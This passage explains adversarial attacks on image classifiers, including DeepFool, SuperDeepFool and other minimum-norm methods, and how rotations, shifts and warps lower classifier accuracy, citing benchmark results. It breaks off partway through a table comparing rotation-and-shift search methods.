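A deep network's gradients change as the image moves, so its boundaries are curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues handle this by treating the network as linear around the current image, moving to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and then making a new approximation. The full procedure is:

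1. Compute the score of every class and the gradient of every score at the current image.
2. For each class other than the one originally predicted, divide the score gap by the length of the gradient difference.
3. Choose the class with the smallest result and move the image by the formula above.
4. If the predicted label is still the original one, go back to step 1. The nearest class may be a different one this time.
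5. Once the label has changed, add up all the movements to get the perturbation.

In practice, the image can end up on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make the final perturbation 2% longer by multiplying it by 1 + η, with η = 0.02.

A one-pixel example shows why the overshoot is useful. Let the score be f(x) = x² − 4, with the original class predicted when the score is positive, and let the pixel start at 4. The score is 12 and the gradient is 8, so the first step lowers the pixel by 12/8 = 1.5, to 2.5. At 2.5, the score is 2.25 and the gradient is 5, so the second step lowers the pixel to 2.05. The third lowers it to about 2.0006. Further steps bring the pixel closer to the boundary at 2 but never reach it. Lengthening the total movement by 2% takes the pixel to about 1.96, past the boundary.

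Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. It converges quickly when the function is nearly linear. In their experiments, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds to fool a network.

DeepFool starts from the network's own prediction and never uses the correct label, so it avoids the label leaking that can distort tests with FGSM. If the network has already misclassified an image, DeepFool measures the distance to another label, which may be the correct one. It stops close to the boundary, where the network gives the old and new classes almost equal confidence.

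### The L∞ version

To minimise the largest change to any pixel value instead, the attacker divides each score gap by the L1 norm of the gradient difference, which is the sum of its absolute values. The perturbation becomes

r = (gap/‖d‖₁) · sign(d).

The formula changes every pixel value by the same amount, as FGSM does, but it also determines that amount. For the two-pixel example with w = (3, 4), it lowers each pixel by 20/7, the smallest FGSM step that reaches the boundary.

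The choice of norm can change which class is nearest. Suppose "frog" has a gap of 3 and a gradient difference of (3, 0), while "truck" has a gap of 3.2 and a gradient difference of (2, 2). "Frog" is nearer in L2 distance (1 versus 1.13), but "truck" is nearer in L∞ distance (0.8 versus 1).

### How DeepFool compared with FGSM

The original experiments, presented in 2016, used six networks and three datasets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image and averaged these ratios over the test set (the validation set for ImageNet). DeepFool found a separate distance for each image, but for FGSM they used a single ε for each network, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images.

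| Network | Dataset | DeepFool, relative size | FGSM, relative size | DeepFool, time per image | FGSM, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Network in Network (NIN) | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 220 ms | 50 ms |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 510 ms | 50 ms |
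| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 800 ms | 80 ms |

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was about 1/500 of the length of the image, and FGSM's was 25 times as long as DeepFool's. On the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's. DeepFool took 4 to 10 times as long to run as FGSM. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop without one, so times are comparable only for the same network.

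Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran an older attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of optimisation problems for each image. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, its perturbations were 4% to 30% longer than DeepFool's, and it took more than 50 seconds per image on NIN. They reported no ImageNet results for it.

Two features of the comparison made FGSM look worse. First, it used the same ε for every image, so images close to the boundary got the same large change as images far from it. This could put FGSM at a severe disadvantage on ImageNet, where the error rate it causes can level off well below 90%, so reaching 90% may take a very large ε.

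The other is the choice of norm. FGSM spreads its change over every pixel value, so its perturbation has a large L2 norm relative to its L∞ norm. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared L∞ norms on the four smaller networks, using the L∞ version of DeepFool, DeepFool still found smaller changes on all four, but its advantage shrank. FGSM's perturbation was 3 times as large as DeepFool's on NIN (0.024 against 0.008, relative to the largest pixel value) and 1.9 times as large on the CIFAR-10 LeNet (0.028 against 0.015).

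Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained NIN further on FGSM images, then measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overstated the improvement and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass through the training data.

### Why DeepFool can miss the minimum

DeepFool is a greedy method. Each step takes the shortest path to the boundary as estimated from the current image, and no later step corrects an earlier one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but they believed it came close.

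Suppose a label changes once the increases to two pixels add up to 4. At the original image, the gradient points only along the first pixel, and the linear approximation puts the boundary 2 away, so DeepFool raises the first pixel by 2. At the new image, the gradient points equally along both pixels, and DeepFool raises each by 1. The total change is (3, 1), with a length of about 3.16. A change of (2, 2) would also have reached the boundary, with a length of about 2.83. DeepFool's perturbation is longer because it still includes the first step, which was in the wrong direction, even though the second step was in the right one.

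*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested whether DeepFool's perturbations are minimal. A minimal L2 perturbation must end on the decision boundary and meet it at a right angle, and DeepFool's did neither. The researchers scaled down the perturbations for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether they still changed the label. Shortening a minimal perturbation at all would restore the original label, but the success rate fell sharply only when the perturbations were about 10% shorter.

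DeepFool's approximation was much worse for ResNet-18 than for LeNet, a smaller and shallower network. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the line perpendicular to the boundary, which would ideally be 1, was 0.89 for LeNet but only 0.14 for ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees.

### Correcting the direction

SuperDeepFool adds a correction to the loop. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient difference at that point, and keeps only the part of the total perturbation along that difference. In the example above, the perturbation is (3, 1) and the gradient difference at the boundary points along (1, 1). The part of (3, 1) along (1, 1) is (2, 2), the shortest change. If the boundary is curved, the corrected image may land back on the original side, so the algorithm then runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the correction.

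Other minimum-norm attacks, as researchers call methods that look for the smallest change, take different approaches:

- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a penalty for failing to change the label. It has to search for a suitable weight, which makes it slow.
- Decoupling direction and norm (DDN) uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the length separately, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure. Fast minimum-norm (FMN) extends this idea to other norms.
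- FAB, which is also part of AutoAttack, projects onto linear approximations of the boundary, as DeepFool does, but keeps pulling the result back towards the original image.
- ALMA uses a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the balance between length and misclassification as it runs.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks on several networks. The table gives the median L2 norm of the perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the average number of gradient calculations per image. The defended network is an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

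| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Gradients | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Gradients | ImageNet, defended ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 |
| C&W | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 |

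On the undefended ImageNet network, DeepFool's median perturbation was more than three times as long as the shortest. The result was similar for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, trained on CIFAR-10, with a median of 0.29 for DeepFool and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.09 spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image would change each by about 0.4 on the 0 to 255 scale, less than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store.

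These figures come from SuperDeepFool's designers, one of whom also designed DeepFool, and they are not entirely consistent. In another test in the same paper, DeepFool's median on a WRN-28-10 network was 0.19, or 0.16 after a search for the shortest successful change in the same direction. Both are well above 0.09. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, ALMA found smaller changes than SuperDeepFool, with a median of 1.26 compared with 1.37, but it used 1,000 gradients and SuperDeepFool used 52. DeepFool's median was 5.31, and it failed to fool the network on 6.6% of the images.

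DeepFool's errors also vary from network to network, so they can distort comparisons. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without pooling layers, which condense neighbouring values. When they measured the median distance with DeepFool, max-pooling increased it from 0.40 to 0.90, making the network look more than twice as robust. With SuperDeepFool, the increase was about 30%, from 0.16 to 0.21.

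### An independent ranking

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*, limiting each to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The attacks did not include SuperDeepFool. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack found, then used these to plot a curve of accuracy against perturbation size. An attack's "optimality" measures how closely its own curve matches that one. It is 100% if the attack equals the best result on every image, and 0% if it never succeeds within the range of perturbation sizes.

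Cinà and colleagues also removed the disadvantage that FGSM had in the original DeepFool experiments by searching for the smallest ε that fooled the network on each image. They doubled ε after a failure or halved it after a success until they had a range, then narrowed it. The table shows results for five CIFAR-10 networks, one undefended and four defended.

| Networks | DeepFool, L2 | DDN, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ | FGSM, L∞ |
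|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 67.2% | 98.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% |
| Network with obscured gradients | 0.9% | 83.2% | 0.9% | 51.8% |
| Average of all five | 40.6% | 92.9% | 46.8% | 62.9% |

DeepFool still beat FGSM on the undefended network, the kind it was designed for, but FGSM did better on average over the five. One defence, which works by making the gradients uninformative, lowers DeepFool's average. In the L2 test, DeepFool fooled the network with this defence on every image, but with changes so large that its optimality was below 1%. FAB, which also uses linear approximations of the boundary, scored below 2% on the same network in two of its three versions and 50% in the third. Without that network, the L∞ averages are 58.3% for DeepFool and 65.7% for FGSM, so the defence doesn't account for the whole difference.

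DeepFool's remaining advantage is speed. In the L2 test on the undefended network, it used 80 backward passes per image, compared with DDN's 1,000. That result comes from the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool. The version in another library, ART, had an optimality of 47.9% on the same network and fooled it on only 78.1% of images, so a distance attributed to "DeepFool" may depend on which implementation produced it.

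Cinà and colleagues found that most of the top attacks share two features: their step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, and they adjust it as they run. DeepFool also adjusts its step size, but for a given score gap, it takes a longer step when the gradient is smaller. Attacks that weren't designed as minimum-norm methods can also do well. Auto-PGD, which works within a fixed budget, tied with DDN at 92.9% in the L2 test when Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful budget on each image. In the L∞ test, the version of Auto-PGD that targets several wrong classes in turn came first, with 97.6%.

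No attack reached 100%, so each one missed a shorter perturbation that another attack had found. Even the shortest distance any of them found might not be the true minimum. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on combining minimum-norm attacks, explains that a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest distance. Running more attacks and keeping the shortest result for each image can lower that bound. The paper also allows runs aimed at a particular wrong class, because a different target can lead the search to a different part of the boundary, and it accepts any misclassification that results.

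## How do ordinary rotations and distortions affect classifiers?

A tilted camera or a cheap lens can distort a picture enough to lower a classifier's accuracy, even though the changes aren't chosen using the network's gradients, as they are in FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. In tests from 2026 on ImageNet photographs, rotations of 15 to 45 degrees lowered the accuracy of two convolutional networks by 8 to 13 percentage points on average. Perspective-like and elastic warps, tested on different sets of networks, lowered accuracy by about 2 to 5 points.

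### Moving the coordinates

To rotate the point (x, y) about the origin by an angle θ, the rule for its new position (x′, y′) is

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ.

The matrix for a rotation by angle θ has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). For 30 degrees, the cosine is about 0.866 and the sine is 0.5, so the point (10, 0) moves to about (8.66, 5). Its distance from the origin is still 10, because 8.66² + 5² ≈ 100. To rotate about the centre of the picture instead, a program subtracts the centre's coordinates before rotating and adds them back afterwards.

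Pixels sit at whole-number positions, so no pixel lies exactly at (8.66, 5). If a program moved each value to the nearest pixel, some pixels would receive two values and others none. Programs therefore usually apply the reverse rotation to each pixel in the new picture to find where its content was in the old one. The content of the new pixel (4, 10), for example, comes from (8.46, 6.66).

Bilinear interpolation estimates the value at that position from the four pixels around it. The position is 0.46 of the way from column 8 to column 9 and 0.66 of the way from row 6 to row 7, and nearer pixels get larger weights:

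| Old pixel | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 0.54 × 0.34 = 0.184 | 100 | 18.4 |
| (9, 6) | 0.46 × 0.34 = 0.156 | 200 | 31.3 |
| (8, 7) | 0.54 × 0.66 = 0.356 | 50 | 17.8 |
| (9, 7) | 0.46 × 0.66 = 0.304 | 150 | 45.5 |

The new pixel's value is the total, 113, which none of the four old pixels had. Rotating a square picture by 90 degrees needs no averaging, because every pixel lands exactly on another pixel's position.

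### Affine, perspective, lens, grid and elastic warps

Other transformations use the same backward lookup and interpolation with a different rule for the coordinates.

- An affine map computes each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant: x′ = ax + by + c and y′ = dx + ey + f. Rotations, shifts, scalings and shears are all affine. The shear x′ = x + 0.2y, y′ = y moves (10, 10) to (12, 10) and leaves (10, 0) in place, so an upright rectangle leans over. Parallel lines stay parallel.
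- A perspective map divides both of those expressions by a third one, gx + hy + 1, which imitates a view of the picture from an angle. With x′ = x/(1 + 0.01x) and y′ = y/(1 + 0.01x), the point (10, 10) moves to (9.1, 9.1) and (100, 10) moves to (50, 5). Straight lines stay straight, but parallel ones can converge.
- A lens distortion moves points towards or away from the centre by an amount that depends on how far out they are. A simple version is r′ = r(1 + kr²), where r is the distance from the centre. With k = −0.1, a point at distance 1 moves in to 0.9, while a point at 0.5 barely moves, to 0.49. Straight lines near the edge then bow outwards.
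- A grid distortion lays a coarse grid over the picture, moves the grid's crossing points and interpolates the movement in between. One part of the picture can stretch while another shrinks.
- An elastic distortion draws a random displacement for every pixel, smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and multiplies them by a strength. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, compare the effect to deforming a rubber sheet.

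### Four causes of error

Rotating a square picture inside its own frame turns the objects in it and also cuts off its corners. The loss is about 10% of the area at 15 degrees and 15% at 30 degrees, and it peaks at about 17% at 45 degrees.

The rotation also leaves empty triangles with the same total area as the cropped corners. Programs often fill these triangles with black, which creates long, sharp edges that ordinary photographs rarely contain. A larger frame keeps the corners but needs more padding. At 45 degrees, the frame has twice the area of the picture, and half of it is black. If the program then shrinks the frame to the classifier's input size, every object shrinks to 71% of its former width.

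Interpolation blurs fine detail. Suppose the columns of a picture alternate between 0 and 200. Shifting the picture sideways by half a pixel averages each 0 with a neighbouring 200, so the stripes become uniform grey. Larger shapes remain, with slightly softer edges.

The fourth cause is that training pictures contain few objects in unusual poses. According to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), the standard training recipe for image classifiers alters the pictures with random crops and horizontal flips. The network therefore trains on many objects that are off-centre, enlarged or mirrored, but few that are tilted or upside down.

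Experimenters can separate some of these causes. Rotating a square picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees loses no corners and needs no padding or interpolation, so any extra errors must come from the orientation. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, used only these angles for photographs, to avoid blank padding. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees and back leaves the objects upright but removes the corners and blurs the detail, so any extra errors must come from that damage.

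An older test of a commercial service came close to this second kind of control. Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, rotated 100 street-view pictures in steps of 3 degrees, with black padding, and submitted them to Google's image-labelling service. At large angles, the service no longer returned most of the labels it had originally given with high confidence. The researchers trained a network to estimate the angle, turned the pictures back and trimmed the padding. Most of the original labels came back even though the pictures had now been interpolated twice, so blur from interpolation was probably not the main cause of the loss. The correction removed both the rotation and the padding, so the test can't separate their effects.

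Apte and colleagues measured agreement with the original labels rather than accuracy. In one of their examples, the top label for a city view changed from "Metropolitan Area" to "Architecture". Their measure counts this as an error, even though the new label also fits.

Unusual poses can also affect classifiers in real photographs, where there is no padding or interpolation. An experiment in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) used photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable to test CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match pictures with text from 400 million examples. CLIP's similarity score for the correct description changed as the toy turned, and was highest on average when the toy was sideways to the camera.

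*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested how unusual viewpoints affect linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the output of a network whose weights stay fixed. With CLIP, accuracy on one set of objects fell from 89.6% at common viewpoints to 63.2% at the worst group of unusual ones. With DINOv2, a Meta network trained on 142 million unlabelled images, it fell from 95.3% to 72.2%. Unlike a 90-degree rotation of a flat photograph, some of those viewpoints hide the parts that identify an object, so missing information probably accounts for some of the loss.

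### Why convolution does not cancel a rotation

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. The weights are the same everywhere, so if the picture shifts by one pixel, the filter's outputs shift by one pixel too, which is called equivariance. Averaging the outputs over all positions then gives invariance, meaning that the result is the same wherever the object is, apart from effects at the edges.

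Rotating an image can stop a filter from detecting an edge. Take a filter with three identical rows of weights, −1, 0 and 1, which detects vertical edges. On a patch with three identical rows of pixel values, 0, 100 and 100, each row contributes 100, so the total is 300. Rotating the patch by 90 degrees gives one row of zeros and two rows of 100s. The −1 and 1 weights now cancel in every row, so the total is zero. The edge is as sharp as before, but the filter doesn't respond to it at any position.

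A network can learn other filters for other orientations, but its design doesn't ensure that it will. Group equivariant networks apply each filter in several rotated copies, so that rotating the picture only rearranges the outputs. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) notes that such networks achieve exact equivariance but require constraints on their architecture. With four copies at right angles, equivariance is guaranteed for rotations by 90 degrees but not by 30.

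Rotation causes a different problem for vision transformers, such as those in CLIP and DINOv2. These models cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and add a positional encoding that marks where the patch came from. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Rotating the image by 90 degrees moves almost every patch to a new position and turns each patch's content on its side. Both changes alter the numbers the network processes.

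A vision transformer needs changes in several places to become equivariant. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) presents a version equivariant to rotation and reflection, with a redesigned patch step, positional encoding and layers that change the resolution.

### Why a shift of one pixel can matter

Convolution by itself handles shifts, but most convolutional networks also subsample, keeping only some of a filter's outputs to save computation. Suppose a filter produces the outputs 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, and the next layer keeps the first, third and fifth, which are 0, 9, 0. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, and the layer keeps 0, 0, 0, losing the feature.

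A shift of two pixels would have been harmless here, because it matches the subsampling step. When a network has several subsampling layers, their steps multiply. ResNet-50 reduces an image 224 pixels wide to 7 positions, a factor of 32, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to pass through all its layers intact, and even then only away from the edges.

Anti-aliasing, which Richard Zhang proposed for these networks in 2019, blurs the outputs before subsampling. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the two sequences above become 0, 2.25, 4.5, 2.25, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 2.25, 4.5, 2.25, 0. The layer now keeps 0, 4.5, 0 from the first and 0, 2.25, 2.25 from the second. The results still differ, but both contain the feature and add up to 4.5.

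Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, fooled pretrained networks about 30% of the time with a fixed one-pixel change, without searching for a harmful one. One of their procedures shrank each picture and placed it inside a larger frame. The networks had not been trained on this layout, which may have contributed to the errors.

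They distinguished full from partial invariance to shifts. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble its training data. Their results rule out full invariance for the networks they tested.

A photograph shifted by one pixel is as typical as the original, so such shifts should correct a classifier's wrong labels about as often as they make correct ones wrong. Accuracy over a whole test set could therefore stay nearly constant while individual labels change.

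Newer networks have the same weakness. A vision transformer divides an image into patches 14 or 16 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images in models such as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The representation is the list of numbers the network computes for an image, so the 40% is not an error rate.

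Shifman and Weiss also tested networks designed to withstand cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Realistic shifts bring new content into the frame, as when a camera turns slightly. A realistic one-pixel shift could still fool these networks 11% of the time.

### Accuracy on rotated and warped photographs

For years, the usual geometric test on ImageNet was a single elastic transform from ImageNet-C, a collection of altered photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. The collection also includes noise, blur, weather effects and compression. Researchers mostly quote one score averaged over all the alterations, which makes the effect of geometric changes hard to isolate.

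In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report ImageNet accuracy separately for several geometric changes. They tested ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network. The table shows accuracy, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Change | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 83.8% |
| Rotation by 15, 30 or 45 degrees in either direction | 67.7% (12.7) | 75.4% (8.4) |
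| Crops from an enlarged picture | 72.6% (7.8) | 78.1% (5.7) |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 0.8 | 75.8% (4.5) | 78.9% (4.9) |
| Moving the four corners by unequal amounts | 77.8% (2.5) | 80.0% (3.7) |

Jiao and colleagues call the last change "affine", but it is closer to a perspective warp. An affine map turns a square into a parallelogram, where both pairs of opposite corners have the same coordinate sums. In their first setting, the corners move to (56, 56), (195, 28), (223, 223) and (28, 195). One opposite pair adds up to (279, 279) and the other to (223, 223). The sums also differ in their other three settings.

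With the corner positions that Jiao and colleagues list, the warped picture covers only 56% to 59% of the frame. If the rest is blank, as it usually is in such warps, the warp leaves about three times as much empty space as the rotations do on average. Yet the warp reduced accuracy much less, so the amount of empty space can't explain the loss under rotation.

Missing content doesn't explain the accuracy loss well either. Each crop in the table removes at least 56% of the photograph, while the rotations remove about 14% on average, all of it at the corners. Rotation still reduced accuracy more in both networks. This suggests that the unfamiliar orientation causes most of the loss, although the comparison is imperfect because random crops are a normal part of training.

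The figure for rotation is an average over six angles, and Jiao and colleagues don't report the angles separately. ResNet-50's average of 67.7% could mean 67.7% accuracy at every angle or, for example, 79%, 70% and 54% at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. The average also doesn't show the worst case, which Engstrom and colleagues found to be much more damaging. The paper by Jiao and colleagues still contains drafting notes, including one about missing quantitative support, and its tables omit the results it mentions for a vision transformer under these changes.

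### CLIP and DINOv2 under elastic warps

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2. The CLIP classifier is zero-shot, meaning it had no training on labelled examples of the classes. It picks the class whose text label most closely matches the picture. DINOv2 has no text component, so its classifier is a linear probe. The table gives the average accuracy over five strengths of elastic warp, on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

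| Classifier | Photographs | Unchanged | Elastic warp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | ImageNet | 68.4% | 63.5% | 4.9 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14, linear probe | ImageNet | 86.6% | 85.0% | 1.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | Food101 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 4.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14, linear probe | Food101 | 94.1% | 89.6% | 4.5 |

DINOv2 lost much less accuracy than CLIP on ImageNet but almost as much on Food101. The two classifiers differ in their training data, in their size (1,136 million parameters for DINOv2 and 304 million for CLIP) and in how they assign labels, so the table can't show which difference matters.

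The warps did less damage than some other changes in the same experiment. On ImageNet, defocus blur lowered the CLIP classifier's accuracy by 8.3 points and a glass-like blur lowered it by 9.4, while random noise lowered it by 2.4. Liu and colleagues chose the strengths to resemble realistic image editing. They report the warp strengths as a scaling factor from 0.01 to 0.05 but don't state how many pixels the content moves, so a stronger warp could reduce accuracy considerably more.

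They also measured how far the warps moved each picture's embedding, or representation. Every embedding has length 1, and they used the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of the original and its altered versions. A radius of 0 means the alterations did not move the embedding. Accuracy generally fell roughly linearly as the radius grew.

With this measure, Liu and colleagues could compare architectures more fairly by pairing CLIP models of similar size and training. The vision transformers had smaller radii than the ResNets for every type of change, including elastic warps. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable. When CLIP and DINOv2 models had the same architecture and size, elastic warps moved DINOv2's embeddings further. DINOv2's smaller drop on ImageNet therefore isn't evidence that its training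 method gives better protection against warps.

Few separate accuracy figures exist for CLIP and DINOv2 under rotation, affine, grid and perspective changes. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested CLIP and two similar models on six kinds of pictures, from food to medical scans. Their list of possible alterations included rotation, grid and perspective changes but not general affine maps, and a language model chose which alterations suited each kind of picture. CLIP had the lowest error of the three models in most comparisons, but the summary scores combine geometric changes with noise and lighting, so this could reflect its tolerance of noise.

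Qiu and colleagues measured how similar a network's outputs were for a written character and its rotated copy. In all four networks they tested, similarity was high up to about 30 degrees and then declined. It fell most in DINOv2, while SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP, was more stable. A large change in the output makes an error more likely, but it doesn't show how often the predicted label changes. Results may also differ for photographs, since the test used letters on a plain background.

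### Recognising that a picture was rotated

Several recent tests measure whether vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, can recognise a rotation. This is different from classification accuracy. A classifier that was perfectly invariant to rotation would give the same output for a picture in every orientation, so it could only guess which way up the picture was. A model with a low score on these tests could therefore still be excellent at classifying rotated objects.

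Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, asked models to choose whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On a set of 50 pictures, the results for people and for OpenAI's GPT-5, without step-by-step prompting, were:

| Rotation | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 99% | 100% |
| 90 degrees | 99% | 41% |
| 180 degrees | 99% | 81% |
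| 270 degrees | 97% | 59% |

The models often confused 90-degree rotations with 270-degree ones. Niu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the task with 1,000 other photographs. It became much better at recognising upside-down pictures, but its accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees kept alternating, with one improving as the other got worse. Niu and colleagues attribute the high scores at 0 degrees to training data that was probably mostly upright, which would make "not rotated" a natural default answer.

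Qiu and colleagues instead asked models whether rotating the first picture could produce the second. GPT-5.2, a later model, answered correctly for 99.5% of pairs of photographs, 92.3% of sketches and 75.6% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, where guessing would score 50%. The photographs and sketches were rotated only by right angles and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, so the choice of angles may explain part of the gap. Most errors were failures to recognise a genuine rotation. The models scored higher when asked only whether two pictures showed the same object, which is closer to a classifier's task.

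## How are the most damaging rotations and distortions found?

The accuracy figures for rotated photographs in the previous section are averages over several angles. An attacker who can choose the angle for each picture does far more damage. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 92.6% of unchanged images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.4% when they rotated each image by a random angle of up to 30 degrees, to 24.7% when they picked the worst angle for each image, and to 2.8% when they could also shift the image by up to 3 pixels.

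Researchers found the most damaging transformations by trying many and checking the results. Following the gradient, which works well for adversarial perturbations, worked badly for rotations and shifts.

### Three ways to search

A rotation followed by a shift has only three parameters: the angle θ, the horizontal shift δu and the vertical shift δv. The attacker looks for the values that maximize the loss J(θₙ, T(x; δu, δv, θ), y), where T(x; δu, δv, θ) is the transformed image and θₙ denotes the network's weights.

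Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They filled the empty areas with black and compared three searches:

- Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each image. The angles are 2 degrees apart. The shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet.
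- Worst of *k* tries *k* random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The main experiments used *k* = 10.
- Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 small steps in the direction that raises the loss. With bilinear interpolation, the chain rule gives the rate at which the loss changes with the angle and with each shift.

Grid search is practical for rotations and distortions only because they have so few parameters. For a CIFAR-10 image, a grid with two options for each of the 3,072 pixel values would have 2^3072 points, so an attacker who changes pixel values needs another method, such as following the gradient.

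Gradient search is a white-box method, so it needs access to the network's gradients. The other two are black-box methods that need only the network's outputs, and ten tries is very few for a black-box attack.

### Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all with standard training. The "worst" columns show accuracy under grid search, where an image counts as correct only if the network labels every version in the grid correctly.

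| Dataset | Unchanged | Random rotation | Worst rotation | Random rotation and shift | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 95.7% | 71.0% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

On all three datasets, choosing the most damaging angle lowered accuracy about four or more times as much as drawing one at random. On ImageNet, for example, accuracy fell by 8 points under random rotation and by 31 under the worst rotation.

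Shifts alone did less damage than rotations alone. The worst shift left accuracy at 89.8% on MNIST, 66.2% on CIFAR-10 and 60.4% on ImageNet. On MNIST, however, combining the two did much more damage than their separate effects suggest. The worst rotation lowered accuracy by 28 points and the worst shift by 10, so rotations or shifts alone caused at most 38% of the digits to be misclassified. The worst combination lowered accuracy by 73 points, so at least 35% of the digits were classified correctly under every rotation and every shift in the grid but misclassified under some combination of the two.

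These figures are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy, because a network can fail between the points of the grid. The gaps between points are widest for ImageNet shifts, at 12 pixels. A one-pixel shift can sometimes change a network's label, so a finer grid would probably have lowered the ImageNet figure further.

The results also depend on ordinary training choices. When Engstrom and colleagues trained the ImageNet network without the usual random crops, its accuracy under the worst rotation and shift fell from 31.4% to 16.5%. Its accuracy on unchanged images was also lower, at 70.8%.

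### Why gradient steps get stuck

The table shows how much accuracy each search left under combined rotations and shifts. A stronger search leaves less.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
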